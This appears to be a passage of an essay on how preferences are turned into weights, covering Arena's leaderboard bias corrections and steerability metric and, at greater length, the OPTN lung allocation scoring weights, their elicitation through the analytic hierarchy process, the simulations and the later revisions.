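Arena corrects for some of the biases it can measure. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into contests. These voters favoured the response on the left, and also favoured models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena added terms to the Bradley–Terry model to remove both effects.

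In June 2026, Arena launched a separate leaderboard for AI agents that also uses data on users' behaviour, such as retries and file downloads. These measures have flaws too. The "steerability" score originally counted only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it, so agents that made more mistakes had more chances to score, and an agent that made none earned no credit. Arena changed the formula in September.

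### Weights for donor lungs

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for allocating donor organs in the United States. Its old lung policy sorted patients into 36 classes. A class boundary was set at 250 nautical miles from the donor, so a patient at 251 miles could rank below a much less urgent patient at 249. Since 2023, each patient has instead received a score, a weighted sum of points for attributes such as urgency.

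OPTN set the weights partly by asking people to compare attributes. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that 196 people took part, mainly transplant professionals and patients. For each pair of attributes, they chose the more important one and rated the difference from 1 (equally important) to 9. This took the average participant eight minutes. The method, the *analytic hierarchy process*, treats these ratings as ratios, so with only two attributes, a rating of 3 gives weights of 75% and 25%.

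| Attribute | Old policy (estimated) | Participants | Policy from 2023 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7% | 18% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% | 25% | 23.6% |
| Under 18 | 4% | 22% | 20% | 18.9% |
| Hard to match biologically | 5% | 18% | 15% | 14.2% |
| Past living donor | – | 11% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Efficient placement (mainly distance) | 81% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

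The participants' column gives equal weight to six groups, such as patients and hospital professionals. Researchers inferred the old policy's weights from how it had ranked patients. The 81% weight for distance compares a patient at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away, and Alcorn notes that the weight would be far lower over realistic distances. If points fell evenly with distance, limiting the range to 1,000 miles would reduce the weight to about 49%.

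Every weight depends on the attribute's range in this way, so people who have different ranges in mind can give different answers. According to OPTN (2020) minutes, someone at a committee meeting suggested that participants may have been thinking of long-term survival, although the exercise asked about one-year survival. The committee later switched to a five-year measure. The minutes also record that many of the patients came from the Washington, D.C., area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part.

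### Means and ends

Zilberstein and colleagues' objection that comparing patients confuses means with ends also applies to comparing attributes. They trace the distinction between means and ends to Dickerson and Sandholm's 2015 work on kidney exchange. As organ allocation in general moved to scores, the blog post *Deceased organ allocation in the U.S., moving towards a more continuous system* (2021) raised a similar worry about plans to set the weights with the analytic hierarchy process. It argued that the method cannot account for how the weights would affect transplant outcomes, or for the incentives they would create for diagnosis and treatment.

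For lungs, the official account answers part of this criticism. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) describes the exercise as one of several sources of evidence. The committee also simulated ten sets of weights and used an optimisation analysis by researchers at MIT. It gave urgency and survival 25% each because an even split produced the best combined survival in the second round of simulations. It gave children 20% partly because higher weights hardly improved their transplant rates. Miller and Alcorn also write that the community wanted urgency and survival to get about a quarter each, but the results in the table are only 18% and 19%.

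The criticism is therefore right about the exercise but too strong about the whole process. The committee looked at outcomes, but the 196 participants in the exercise were not asked to choose between them. In one simulation, 260 patients died waiting and the median distance between donor and recipient was 353 nautical miles. In another, 280 died and the median was 236. Asking participants which result they preferred would have shown directly how they valued lives against travel.

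The policy's first known failure came from errors in the simulations, which better questions would not have prevented. The simulations had suggested that a weight of about 5% on blood type would do most to even out patients' chances. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) records a correction for blood type in September 2023, six months after the policy began. In a public comment on OPTN's page about the update, Neeraj Sinha writes that transplant rates for patients with blood type O had fallen unexpectedly because the simulations had underestimated the effect of removing an earlier priority for exact blood-type matches.

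People also did not always follow the policy. In October 2025, federal officials documented a rise in lungs going to patients out of the official order. The rise coincided with the new system. OPTN's board responded the next month by voting to raise the weight on efficient placement from 10% to 15% and cut the other weights in proportion. It wanted to reduce travel and complexity so that staff would follow the ranking more often. The weight could therefore change without anyone valuing short distances more.

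The change took effect in May 2026 and expires after 12 months unless the board adopts, amends or replaces it. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the medical experts on the lung committee had unanimously opposed it. The dispute leaves it unclear whether the preferences of the board, the committee, the patients or the people who took part in the exercise should count as the principal's.

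Judging whether the change worked will also be hard. An anonymous transplant physician commented that out-of-order allocation had already been falling because of public scrutiny. OPTN plans to treat the nine months before the change as a separate period of increased awareness, which should help separate the effect of scrutiny from that of the new weights.
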